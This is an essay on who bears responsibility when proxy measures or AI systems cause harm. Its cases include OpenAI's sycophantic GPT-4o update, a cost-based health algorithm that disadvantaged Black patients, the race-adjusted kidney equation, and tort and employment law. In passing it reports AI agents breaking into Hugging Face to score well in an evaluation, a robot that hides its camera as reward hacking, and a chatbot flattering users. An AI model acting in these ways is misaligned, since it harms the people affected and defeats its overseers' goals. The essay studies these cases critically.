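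Martin Hilbert argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*PNAS*, 2026) that what a machine-learning system produces always reflects many layers of human intention, and that responsibility belongs to the people behind each layer. Somebody must choose the system's objective before it can begin to learn. People also select the training data, decide who will use the system and for what, write the instructions it receives, and watch or fail to watch what happens afterwards.

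Each person's responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the result and how far they could foresee it. Hilbert compares developers to people who make dice. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chose the range of results but not any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the maker of the fair die should at least warn people that this can happen. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose developers shaped the odds without choosing the words. Hilbert grades their fault on the *Model Penal Code*'s scale, from purpose down to negligence.

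Hilbert thinks that automation leaves the chain of intention "only more or less attenuated", and that the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that owed nothing to any human. He holds that when a system does something unexpected in pursuit of a goal a person gave it, that person's responsibility for choosing the goal deepens. He applies this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face to try to score better in a security evaluation. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI, which gives him a professional interest in the question but doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

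In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias reached a very different conclusion, arguing that machines that keep learning create a "responsibility gap" (cited in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. But the maker of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". If nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did, it seems unfair to blame anyone, and the machine itself can't be blamed.

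Mukherjee and Chang think the gap widens when systems direct other systems. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it sets up further systems that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was ordinary, and the user may have had no idea how the system would carry it out. Mukherjee and Chang propose examining what the system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence about the people who built and ran it.

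Matthias's argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it, which philosophers dispute in human cases too. Developers are almost never to blame if they must foresee the particular sentence that a chatbot will write, but they often are if they need only foresee the kind of harm. Unpredictable details don't excuse a developer who could predict the general pattern, just as they don't excuse an education authority that ignored the likelihood of cheating.

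A different objection to Hilbert's view is that developers can choose an objective without intending its exploitation. He cites Anscombe on intending the means we choose, but developers rarely choose reward hacking as a means. If a cleaning robot learns to cover its own camera so that it sees no dirt, the room stays dirty. This defeats the developers' purpose, so they can't have intended the covered camera as a way of achieving it, and at most they foresaw it.

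Hilbert says that liability doesn't require anyone to have intended a specific output, as long as their intentional decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. This is a reasonable standard, but it depends mainly on what people could foresee rather than what they intended. We can follow the chain of intentions to find whom to question, but not to decide how much they are to blame, since every harm an institution does can be traced to some deliberate human choice, including many that were sensible at the time. Hilbert's chain includes both an investor who paid for a chatbot and the engineer who ignored a warning about it.

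A responsibility gap may also be less troubling than it sounds. When an employee games a target, she and her employer may both deserve blame, but a trained system that does the same can't bear any. If blame isn't a fixed amount, the developers don't have to take on what an employee would have borne, just as the executives at Wells Fargo wouldn't have been more to blame if their staff had been sleepwalking. The developers deserve the blame that their own choices and knowledge warrant. Sometimes this will be very little, even though the harm is serious, and the victims may still be owed compensation.

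### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one such failure. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval was a proxy for helpfulness, but people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

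Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off and were uneasy about its tone, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

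Hilbert's approach works well for finding the people to question. Identifiable people chose to add the approval signal, others decided to release the model, and others were responsible for watching it afterwards. Users were involved too, but someone who presses thumbs-up to say "I liked this" hardly intends a chatbot to flatter strangers. Hilbert's idea that responsibility follows intention fits less well, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted flattery, and the plan would have worked better if users had approved only of good answers.

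Matthias's responsibility gap is narrow in this case, because the kind of harm was foreseeable. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, published evidence that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. OpenAI had also published guidelines instructing its models not to be sycophantic. Its staff therefore knew, or could easily have learned, specifically how approval diverges from helpfulness. They may not have been able to predict how strong the effect would be once they combined several changes, so it is harder to justify blaming them for its strength.

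The decision to release seems worse than the decision to add the signal. Approval can be useful, since a thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong. But the trial with users again measured whether people liked the answers, so it was not an independent check, and a model that flatters people should do well in it. The testers' unease was the only evidence in OpenAI's account that didn't share this flaw, and the company gave it less weight than the flawed evidence.

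Whether this was reckless depends on what the decision-makers were thinking. If they suspected that the testers had noticed a real problem and went ahead because the numbers were good, they consciously took a risk. If they thought the testers' unease was a matter of taste, they were at most negligent for not asking about the reasons for it. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which was the case, and the company was describing its own conduct after the event. A few days of testing for flattery would have been a very small burden compared with the risk to people who were asking a chatbot for advice about their lives.

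It counts in OpenAI's favour that it withdrew the model within days of observing the harm, while Wells Fargo kept its targets for 12 years after its investigators' memo. A quick withdrawal can't excuse the release, but it limits what the company has to answer for. OpenAI would have a much weaker defence if it released another model trained on users' approval without first testing it for flattery.

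## What changes when a better measure becomes available

The claim that a measure is the best available can go out of date. An education authority that tests only reading and mathematics might have been right to do so in 2015 and wrong by 2025, even if nothing about the test or the schools had changed, because by then it could have bought a decent science test. Its defence weakens as it gets closer to having the better measure.

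### From an idea to a measure in use

The authority's officials would like to know everything that each child understands. They can imagine a measure of that, but they learn nothing from doing so except that every measure is imperfect, which they already knew. Nobody knows how to build such a measure, so they don't have to explain why they aren't using it. A parent who complains that scores miss a child's love of learning has given them a reason to put less pressure on the scores, but not a replacement measure.

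They could develop a science paper, perhaps in two years. To describe what it would cover, they have to say what the present test leaves out, so by this stage they know specifically how the test is flawed. They can also estimate the size of the error by trying a rough version of the new paper on a few hundred pupils. They may keep using the present test in the meantime, but they now ought to find out whether the new paper is worth developing, and to start work if it is.

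If a neighbouring authority already uses a science paper and would share it for £8 a pupil, the officials can no longer say that no better measure is available. They can argue only that the paper isn't worth the price, and they should be able to support this with figures, much as a court may ask a manufacturer why it rejected a safer design. If they want another year to decide, they owe schools and parents a reason for the delay and a date for the decision.

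Finally, the authority may already have bought the better test and have the pupils' marks on file. Officials can then see which schools the old test misjudged, and whether they have been replacing good heads and keeping bad ones. If they go on using reading and mathematics alone, they need evidence against the new marks, not just the fact that the league table has always worked this way.

People in different positions can learn of a better measure at different times. If the authority has had the marks on file for a year without telling a head teacher, she can't be to blame for not using them.

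### Believing that there is an alternative

Neil Levy's view that blame requires awareness of alternatives seems to fit these stages well. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he allows that people may not need "genuine access" to alternatives, as long as they have "epistemic access" to them. An official who wrongly believes that the neighbour will share its paper therefore meets his condition, but one who has never heard of the paper may not. The official must also understand why the alternative matters, so if she knows about the science paper but mistakes it for a harder version of the reading test, she has a possible excuse.

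However, Levy's condition concerns alternative acts, and a better measure is only one source of alternatives. The authority could have stopped replacing heads on the basis of test scores even if no other test existed, and its officials presumably knew that. A better measure changes how good the alternatives look. When people say they had no choice, they usually mean that every other choice had unacceptable drawbacks, and a replacement measure with few drawbacks makes that hard to say.

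Carolina Sartorio's objection adapts a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to commit a crime for his own reasons. Without his knowledge, Black has put a device in his brain that would have made him commit it if he had wavered, but Jones never wavers, so the device does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the crime, yet he seems to be to blame, since the device played no part in what he did. In *Ignorance, alternative possibilities, and the epistemic conditions for responsibility*, Sartorio (2016) argues that a person's belief that she has no alternative likewise doesn't excuse her if it played no part in her deliberation.

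Many users of flawed measures may be in a similar position. An official who believes there is no other test may prefer the current one anyway because her schools do well on it. If so, the lack of alternatives isn't her reason for using it, and she can't fairly offer it as an excuse. Sartorio seems right about this official, while Levy's condition helps explain why people excuse a colleague who searched hard for another test and found none.

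The two officials may look the same to others until a better measure becomes available. The one who had been searching for one should then be keen to try it. If the other has said for ten years that nothing better exists, and now raises a new objection to the science paper every spring, people have some reason to doubt that the lack of an alternative was ever her reason for keeping the old measure. They should still check her objections, since one of them may be right.

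### What a better measure is worth

In the two-subject school, the ideal proxy loss is about 2.4, the gap between the best possible total of 6.64 and the 4.25 that comes from maximising reading alone. Neth points out that switching to the true measure is worthwhile if it uses resources worth no more than this loss. The authority should therefore adopt a full test of both subjects if running it would use resources worth 2 points of learning, but not if it would use resources worth 3.

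This compares a perfect measure with an old one that people have optimised as far as possible, and real choices are seldom like that. A more realistic new test might give science only half the weight it deserves. A head who maximises her score on that test would get about 3.74 in reading and 2.74 in science, a total of 6.47, which recovers more than nine-tenths of the loss. Even a test that gives science a tenth of its proper weight would raise the total to about 5.05. The figures would differ in other examples, but flaws in the new measure are a weak objection to adopting it when the old one leaves out something important entirely.

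The benefit of a better measure also depends on how hard people optimise the old one. For a head who starts at (3, 3) and stops before taking anything from science, a perfect test would add only 0.06 to the total. So an authority that can't yet afford the science paper can avoid much of the harm by attaching weaker consequences to the reading scores, and it has a strong obligation to do so until it introduces the paper.

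An authority may not know whether its present measure is doing harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, assuming the person uses it sensibly. The same reasoning shows the most an authority should give up for information that isn't free. Suppose that optimising the measure has a probability of 0.8 of yielding a gain of 10 and a probability of 0.2 of yielding a loss of 30, while stopping yields 0. The expected value of optimising is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so without more information the authority should go on. A perfect test would let it go on in the good case and stop in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The test is therefore worth up to 8 − 2 = 6, three times the expected value of optimising without it.

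Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the table shows the value of a less reliable test, assuming it is right equally often whether or not the measure is doing harm.

| How often the test is right | Expected value with the test | Most that the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 8 | 6 |
| 90 per cent | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 60 per cent | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 55 per cent | 2 | 0 |

On these figures, a test is worth something only if it is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If it is right 55 per cent of the time, even a bad result would not make stopping the better choice.

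The value of the test depends heavily on whose losses are counted. The loss of 30 falls on the pupils. If an official counts only the effects on her own career, and the scores will please her superiors either way, she would carry on whatever the test found, so it is worth nothing to her. People who complain that a proper study would waste money may be making this kind of calculation without realising it.

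### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial algorithms to pick the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital.

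The algorithm was meant to find the patients who most needed care, and it used cost as a proxy for need. It took a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted how much her care would cost the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

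The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. A simulation then replaced healthier white patients just above that score with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the score from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

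The algorithm was built to predict cost, and did so quite accurately. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less on average, because they got less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, to discrimination, and to lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. A manufacturer who checked the predictions against later costs would have seen nothing wrong, because those costs also understated Black patients' illness.

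The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in its highest-risk group.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
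| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which was also sicker overall. The new group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if saving money is also an aim, as the manufacturer could fairly say it was. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and that they increase some other kinds of spending, so total cost was a doubtful choice even for saving money.

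Doctors who saw the scores corrected a little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent. So a hospital could not answer the criticism by saying that doctors always made the final decision.

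When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same data and training process but had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost instead. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

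Before this work, the manufacturer could have developed a better measure, since its claims data already contained diagnoses. Afterwards, it had a tested alternative that needed little new technical work. The manufacturer deserves credit for checking the finding and working on a remedy, but when the study came out, the improved version was still only planned for a future round of development. A company that has confirmed such an error can reasonably take some months to test the remedy. If it kept selling the old version for years without telling hospitals, it would be doing so knowing that the error had been observed.

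New York State's financial services and health departments responded quickly. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. It was sensible to put the burden of proof on the company, which had the data. It is less clear that hospitals should simply have stopped using the scores. The study gives good evidence that changing what the algorithm predicts would help, but it doesn't show whom doctors would have chosen without the scores.

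The new measure, a count of recorded chronic conditions, has a related flaw, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe the same problem in an attempt to find out which details in medical records best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were strong predictors, because the records showed who used health care, and people who use it more are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed. Counting recorded conditions is still much better than counting costs, but a hospital that adopted the new measure and thought the problem solved would again overlook people who get too little care.

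### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) recounts that researchers modified a standard equation in 1999 to give Black patients a different result from everyone else. They relied on a false theory about racial differences in creatinine and on studies with few Black participants.

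The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied their estimated kidney function by 1.159, so a Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 millilitres a minute got a result of almost 21. Patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below, so some Black patients joined the queue months or years later than white patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. Many others waited longer to see a specialist.

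In 2021 a national task force recommended an equation without race. On 27 July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing out organs in the United States, barred transplant programmes from using the old formulas (SRTR, 2024).

The replacement was less obviously a better measure here than in the health algorithm's case. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published the new equation in 2021, reported that it typically underestimated Black patients' kidney function by about as much as the old one had overestimated it, and overestimated everyone else's. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the estimate is used. For a transplant list, overestimating a patient's kidney function delays her place in the queue, while underestimating it gives her a place somewhat early. But if doctors use an underestimate to choose the dose of a toxic drug,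 she can get too little treatment.

Inker's team obtained more accurate results by also measuring a second substance, cystatin C, but that test cost more and fewer laboratories offered it. Its price was hardly an excuse for keeping the old equation, since hospitals could immediately adopt the new equation that didn't require cystatin C and order the extra test when a patient's result was close to 20.

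### What is owed to those already harmed

A new equation helps future patients but doesn't restore the years of waiting time that others have already lost. OPTN first proposed, in *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate*, letting hospitals apply to restore that time, with participation "encouraged, but not mandatory". Two patients with the same claim could then have been treated differently because only one's hospital was willing to search its files.

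The final rule required every hospital to take part. Healio's *Black patients impacted by eGFR race coefficient can modify transplant waitlist time* (2023) reports that the board passed it unanimously in December 2022, to take effect on 5 January 2023. Kidney programmes had until 3 January 2024 to tell all registered candidates about the review, check their entire waiting lists and apply for a correction for everyone eligible (OPTN, 2025). A Black candidate qualified if records showed an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. OPTN then backdated the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test.

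In 2023, Jazmin Evans learned that her waiting time for a kidney should have started in 2015, not April 2019. According to Good Morning America, she said the average wait for her blood type was four to five years, so she could already have had a transplant. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 patients' waiting times had been corrected by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, and 7,484 of those patients had received a transplant by then. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy began, then levelled off.

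The hospitals owed these patients a correction whether or not anyone was to blame for the old equation. Someone who takes another person's coat by honest mistake doesn't deserve blame, but she has to give it back. Duties of repair depend on who suffered the loss, who caused it or benefited from it, and who can put it right. So an institution shouldn't wait to settle questions of blame before helping the people it harmed, and it can help them without admitting that it acted badly.

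A possible objection is that every correction moves somebody else down the queue, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other patients, and a commentary and several doctors concluded from this that nobody else lost out. That may be too optimistic, because transplants were increasing overall during the period, and other patients might have gained more from the increase without the corrections. A stronger answer is that patients who had moved ahead because of the error never had a good claim to those places. They weren't at fault, but letting them keep the advantage would have left the whole loss with the people who had been wronged.

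CU Anschutz reports a finding by Jesse Schold that only 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the year after the rule began. Some of the rest had lost no waiting time, or had learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. But Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study of transplant rates, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some centres may also have had more resources to find old test results and results from other hospitals. A patient who had moved or had seen few doctors would find it hardest to prove her claim, although the error may have hurt her as much as anyone.

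When an institution has caused an error and controls most of the records, it should not make the victims bear all the uncertainty. OPTN could, for example, have given patients with missing records a standard credit of waiting time, based on the usual gain among similar patients. Some would have received time they hadn't lost, which would have disadvantaged other patients, so the credit would have to be cautious. But requiring proof also causes errors, all of which harm people the old equation had already disadvantaged.

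Extra waiting time also doesn't help patients who died before the correction, who had already had a transplant after years of avoidable dialysis, or who never reached the list. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* quotes a doctor who says that getting onto the list remains the main difficulty. Hospitals can't return what these patients lost, but they could tell them or their families what happened, and check whether any treatment they missed because of the delay is still possible. It is harder to say whether hospitals also owe them money, because for most patients nobody can show that an earlier referral would have led to a kidney.

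Health systems that used the cost algorithm have a similar duty. They can't give a patient the nurse she should have had in 2014, but they may still have her claims data. They could rescore their old patients by need, find those they wrongly passed over, and invite the ones who are still ill to join a care programme now. This would take much less work than the kidney programmes' review, since a computer could identify most of the patients. But each health system would have to decide to do it, because there is no national queue for care programmes and no body like OPTN to order a review.

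### Reasons for delay

People who want to postpone a better measure often say that switching would cost too much. This can be a good reason, and it was partly true for kidney transplants. The Alliance, an organisation for organ donation professionals, describes a significant burden on transplant centres, which suddenly had to re-examine patients who had moved close to the front of the queue. But most of the cost of switching comes once, while the old measure does harm every year. If a new test costs 5 to introduce and prevents a loss of 2.4 a year, the losses prevented exceed the cost early in the third year. The institution also bears the cost itself, whereas pupils or patients suffer most of the harm, so it has a motive to exaggerate the cost and overlook the harm.

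In the case of the health algorithm, the cost argument is weak because the manufacturer could change the measure and keep nearly everything else. Anyone who argues that a better measure would cost too much should at least get an estimate first. An authority that says a science paper would be too expensive, but has never asked its neighbour the price, does not yet have a reason to delay.

Another worry is that new results can't be compared with old ones. An education authority that changes its test in September can't easily tell the following summer whether its schools have improved. Institutions can sometimes recalculate old results, as hospitals did by putting past creatinine readings into the new equation. The authority can't give today's science paper to children who left years ago, but it can run both tests together for a year or two and see how the scores are related. During that time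 it should not judge anyone on the old test alone.

Comparability also has less value if the old figures were misleading. Even a long, consistent series of cost predictions would have been very little help to a hospital in judging whether it was reaching the sickest patients. Critics may accuse a school authority that changes its test of moving the goalposts. Neth defends doing so in disputes about whether machines are intelligent, arguing that people have good reason to change a test when they find that a system can pass it without having the quality it was meant to detect. The authority can make the same defence if it changes its test because of the flaw and not because the results were embarrassing.

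The most serious reason for delay is that the new measure might fail once people have to meet it. Thomas and Uminsky describe targets for waiting times in English emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations so they could move staff to the emergency room, and others kept patients waiting in ambulances. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. A health system that started paying its hospitals by the number of chronic conditions among their patients could expect them to record more conditions.

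This risk applies to the old measure too, so it supports delay only if the new one is likely to fail sooner or do more damage. The old one may also have an advantage, because its users have learned to allow for some of its flaws. The sensible response is usually to introduce the new measure without rewards or penalties, watch how it works, and add them gradually. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures together with people's own accounts of what is happening, and involving the people the measures affect most. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and respect for colleagues. Neth warns that even a set of measures can miss something.

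A user could also plan to keep changing the measure. Neth discusses a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the user works out, at each point, how much good a little more of each feature would do for the resources it takes. The user then optimises a proxy that includes the features where this is largest and smallest, while keeping the others fixed. Under their Compactness condition, this process leads to the best feasible state. At (4, 2) in the two-subject school, for example, resources do four times as much good in science as in reading, so the measure has to include science. But anyone who could work this out for every feature would have little need for a proxy. Neth concludes more modestly that people can sometimes avoid proxy failure by changing the measure over time. On that view, the prospect that a new measure will eventually fail is a reason to plan its replacement.

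### When hindsight may condemn earlier use

People who used a flawed measure aren't necessarily to blame just because somebody later found a better one. Whether they were to blame depends on what they could have found out at the time, and whether looking would then have seemed worth the trouble. In hindsight, we can see that the health algorithm's reliance on cost harmed patients. The 84 per cent improvement also makes the solution look obvious, although an industry full of skilled people hadn't adopted it.

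Good's kind of calculation can help if we use the probabilities that were reasonable at the earlier date. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers had known for at least two decades that spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. So anyone who used cost to measure need had good reason to suspect an error, and could have checked by comparing the illnesses of Black and white patients with the same score. The check would have taken little effort for a company with millions of patients' claims, and the potential harm was large. We can therefore fairly condemn the manufacturer in hindsight for not making the comparison sooner, unless its staff had reasons that the study doesn't mention.

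In the manufacturer's defence, nearly everyone in the field used cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Common practice makes a company's mistake easier to understand and might reduce its blame somewhat. But it can't show that the practice was reasonable, because a whole industry can fail to check something it has the data to check. Individual doctors are much easier to excuse, since they saw a score for one patient at a time and had no way to compare thousands.

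In hindsight, most doctors who used the kidney equation deserve less blame, because for years laboratories printed the adjusted figure on their reports and guidelines recommended it. The people who wrote and kept the guidelines had more opportunity to notice how weak the evidence for the adjustment was. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped adjusting for race in 2017, four years before the national recommendation, which suggests that other large hospitals could have questioned the practice by then. A transplant programme that kept the old equation after the 2021 recommendation had little excuse, even though OPTN did not forbid it until the following year.

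Adopting a better measure is not by itself evidence that an institution was to blame for using the old one. If people treated it as an admission of blame, institutions would have a reason to avoid developing better measures and to ignore the results when others developed them. It is fairer to judge institutions by when they had reason to suspect an error and how they responded. An authority that introduces a science test after the first pilot with worrying results may have nothing to apologise for. If it had ignored ten years of written complaints from secondary schools before doing so, it would have much to explain.

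## What the law requires of those who know a measure or design is flawed

Courts regularly decide when an institution had reason to suspect a danger and whether it did enough in response. Most of their rules concern products and working practices, but a manager who uses a flawed measure can treat each rule as a detailed proposal about how careful she should be. The rules differ on what a defendant must have known, whether a better option must have existed, and who bears the burden of proof.

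### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing north. Several other tugs on the route heard storm warnings on the radio and took shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owners could say they had done what nearly everyone did.

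In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs liable for failing to equip them with working radio receivers, although carrying receivers was not yet standard practice. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

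The owners could be held responsible without knowing that this storm was coming, because tugs often meet storms and a cheap receiver would have warned the crew. Those who had lost barges and coal had to identify a precaution the owners could have taken and show that it would have helped. The example of the other tugs largely established both points.

By this standard, the company that sold the health-cost algorithm couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that its competitors predicted cost too. Common practice is still evidence, since a precaution that nobody takes may be useless or far too expensive. But Hand didn't require the tug owners to invent anything, because shops already sold radios.

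### Comparing the burden with the risk

Hand gave a more general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man paid to look after it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

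For example, the company with the boiler helpline could pay £20,000 each winter to have someone ring back a sample of callers. Without these calls, there is a 10 per cent chance that the advisers' bonuses will cause a loss of £500,000 through illness and burst pipes, which is an expected loss of £50,000. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the fair test of negligence is whether the calls would prevent more than £20,000 of that expected loss. If they reduce the chance to 4 per cent, they prevent £30,000 and the company should pay for them. If they reduce it only to 8 per cent, they prevent £10,000, and the company can reasonably spend the money on something else.

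The negligence test uses the probability and loss that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, so a manager has no defence if she carelessly underestimated either. The test also counts the customers' losses in full. The claimant normally has to prove negligence, which in practice means naming a better course of action.

Hand later conceded that judges can rarely put numbers on these quantities. Many people also dislike the idea that a company may leave someone in danger because protecting her would cost too much. In mock-jury experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, people tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed lives against costs before choosing a design. If real jurors react the same way, companies have a reason not to do the analysis, even though a company that honestly considers a risk takes more care than one that never considers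 it.

### Safer designs and exploding cigars

In American courts, someone who claims that a product's design is defective often has to show that a safer design was possible. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant has to prove, usually with an expert's help, that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product, but she doesn't have to build it. A design can be defective even if the company didn't know about the risk, as long as the risk was foreseeable.

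The *Restatement* makes an exception for products that are so dangerous, and of so little use, that no reasonable company would sell them. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets fire to a man's beard. There may be no safer design for an exploding cigar, but the company could have decided not to make one. Doctors who prescribed arrhythmia drugs to patients with few symptoms could likewise have decided not to prescribe them.

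California's rule is easier on claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. This seems fairer where only the manufacturer has the test results. A parent can't easily prove that a better school test was feasible, but an education authority can say which tests it considered and why it rejected them. A claimant who must prove everything will often lose because records are missing, even if the defendant was careless.

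### Less discriminatory tests

US employment law restricts employers' use of flawed proxy measures. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing marks in two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

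Congress wrote this approach into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice disproportionately excludes people of a particular group, such as one race or sex. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a less discriminatory effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

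An employer can therefore lose at the second stage even if it did not know its test was flawed and nobody had found a better one. The alternative matters only if the present test is useful. The word "refuses" suggests that the employer must know about the alternative by then, but courts have not settled exactly what counts as a refusal. Like the education authority, an employer may keep a useful but imperfect test until somebody offers a better one.

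The statute is still in force and employers owe applicants the same care as before, but they are less likely to have to prove they took it because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. Workers can still sue, but they have to find their own lawyers and statisticians.

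### What anyone could have discovered

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and its definition of damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can presume some of these points if the manufacturer withholds evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

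Nobody has to identify a better design, and a product doesn't count as defective merely because a better one appears later. The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, as with software that it updates, the defence must also cover that later period. The directive lets member states remove the defence for some kinds of product.

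This defence does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew. The EU's earlier directive had a similar defence, and in 1997 the European Court of Justice held that it depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what is usual in the industry. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

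A company therefore can't gain this defence by halting its own research, as Meta halted its study of people who gave up Facebook, if other scientists could have discovered the same thing. The standard is much stricter than any moral view that excuses people for failing to notice a flaw. A small manufacturer may have read everything it reasonably could and still be liable because a specialist on another continent knew more.

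### The claim against Meta and YouTube

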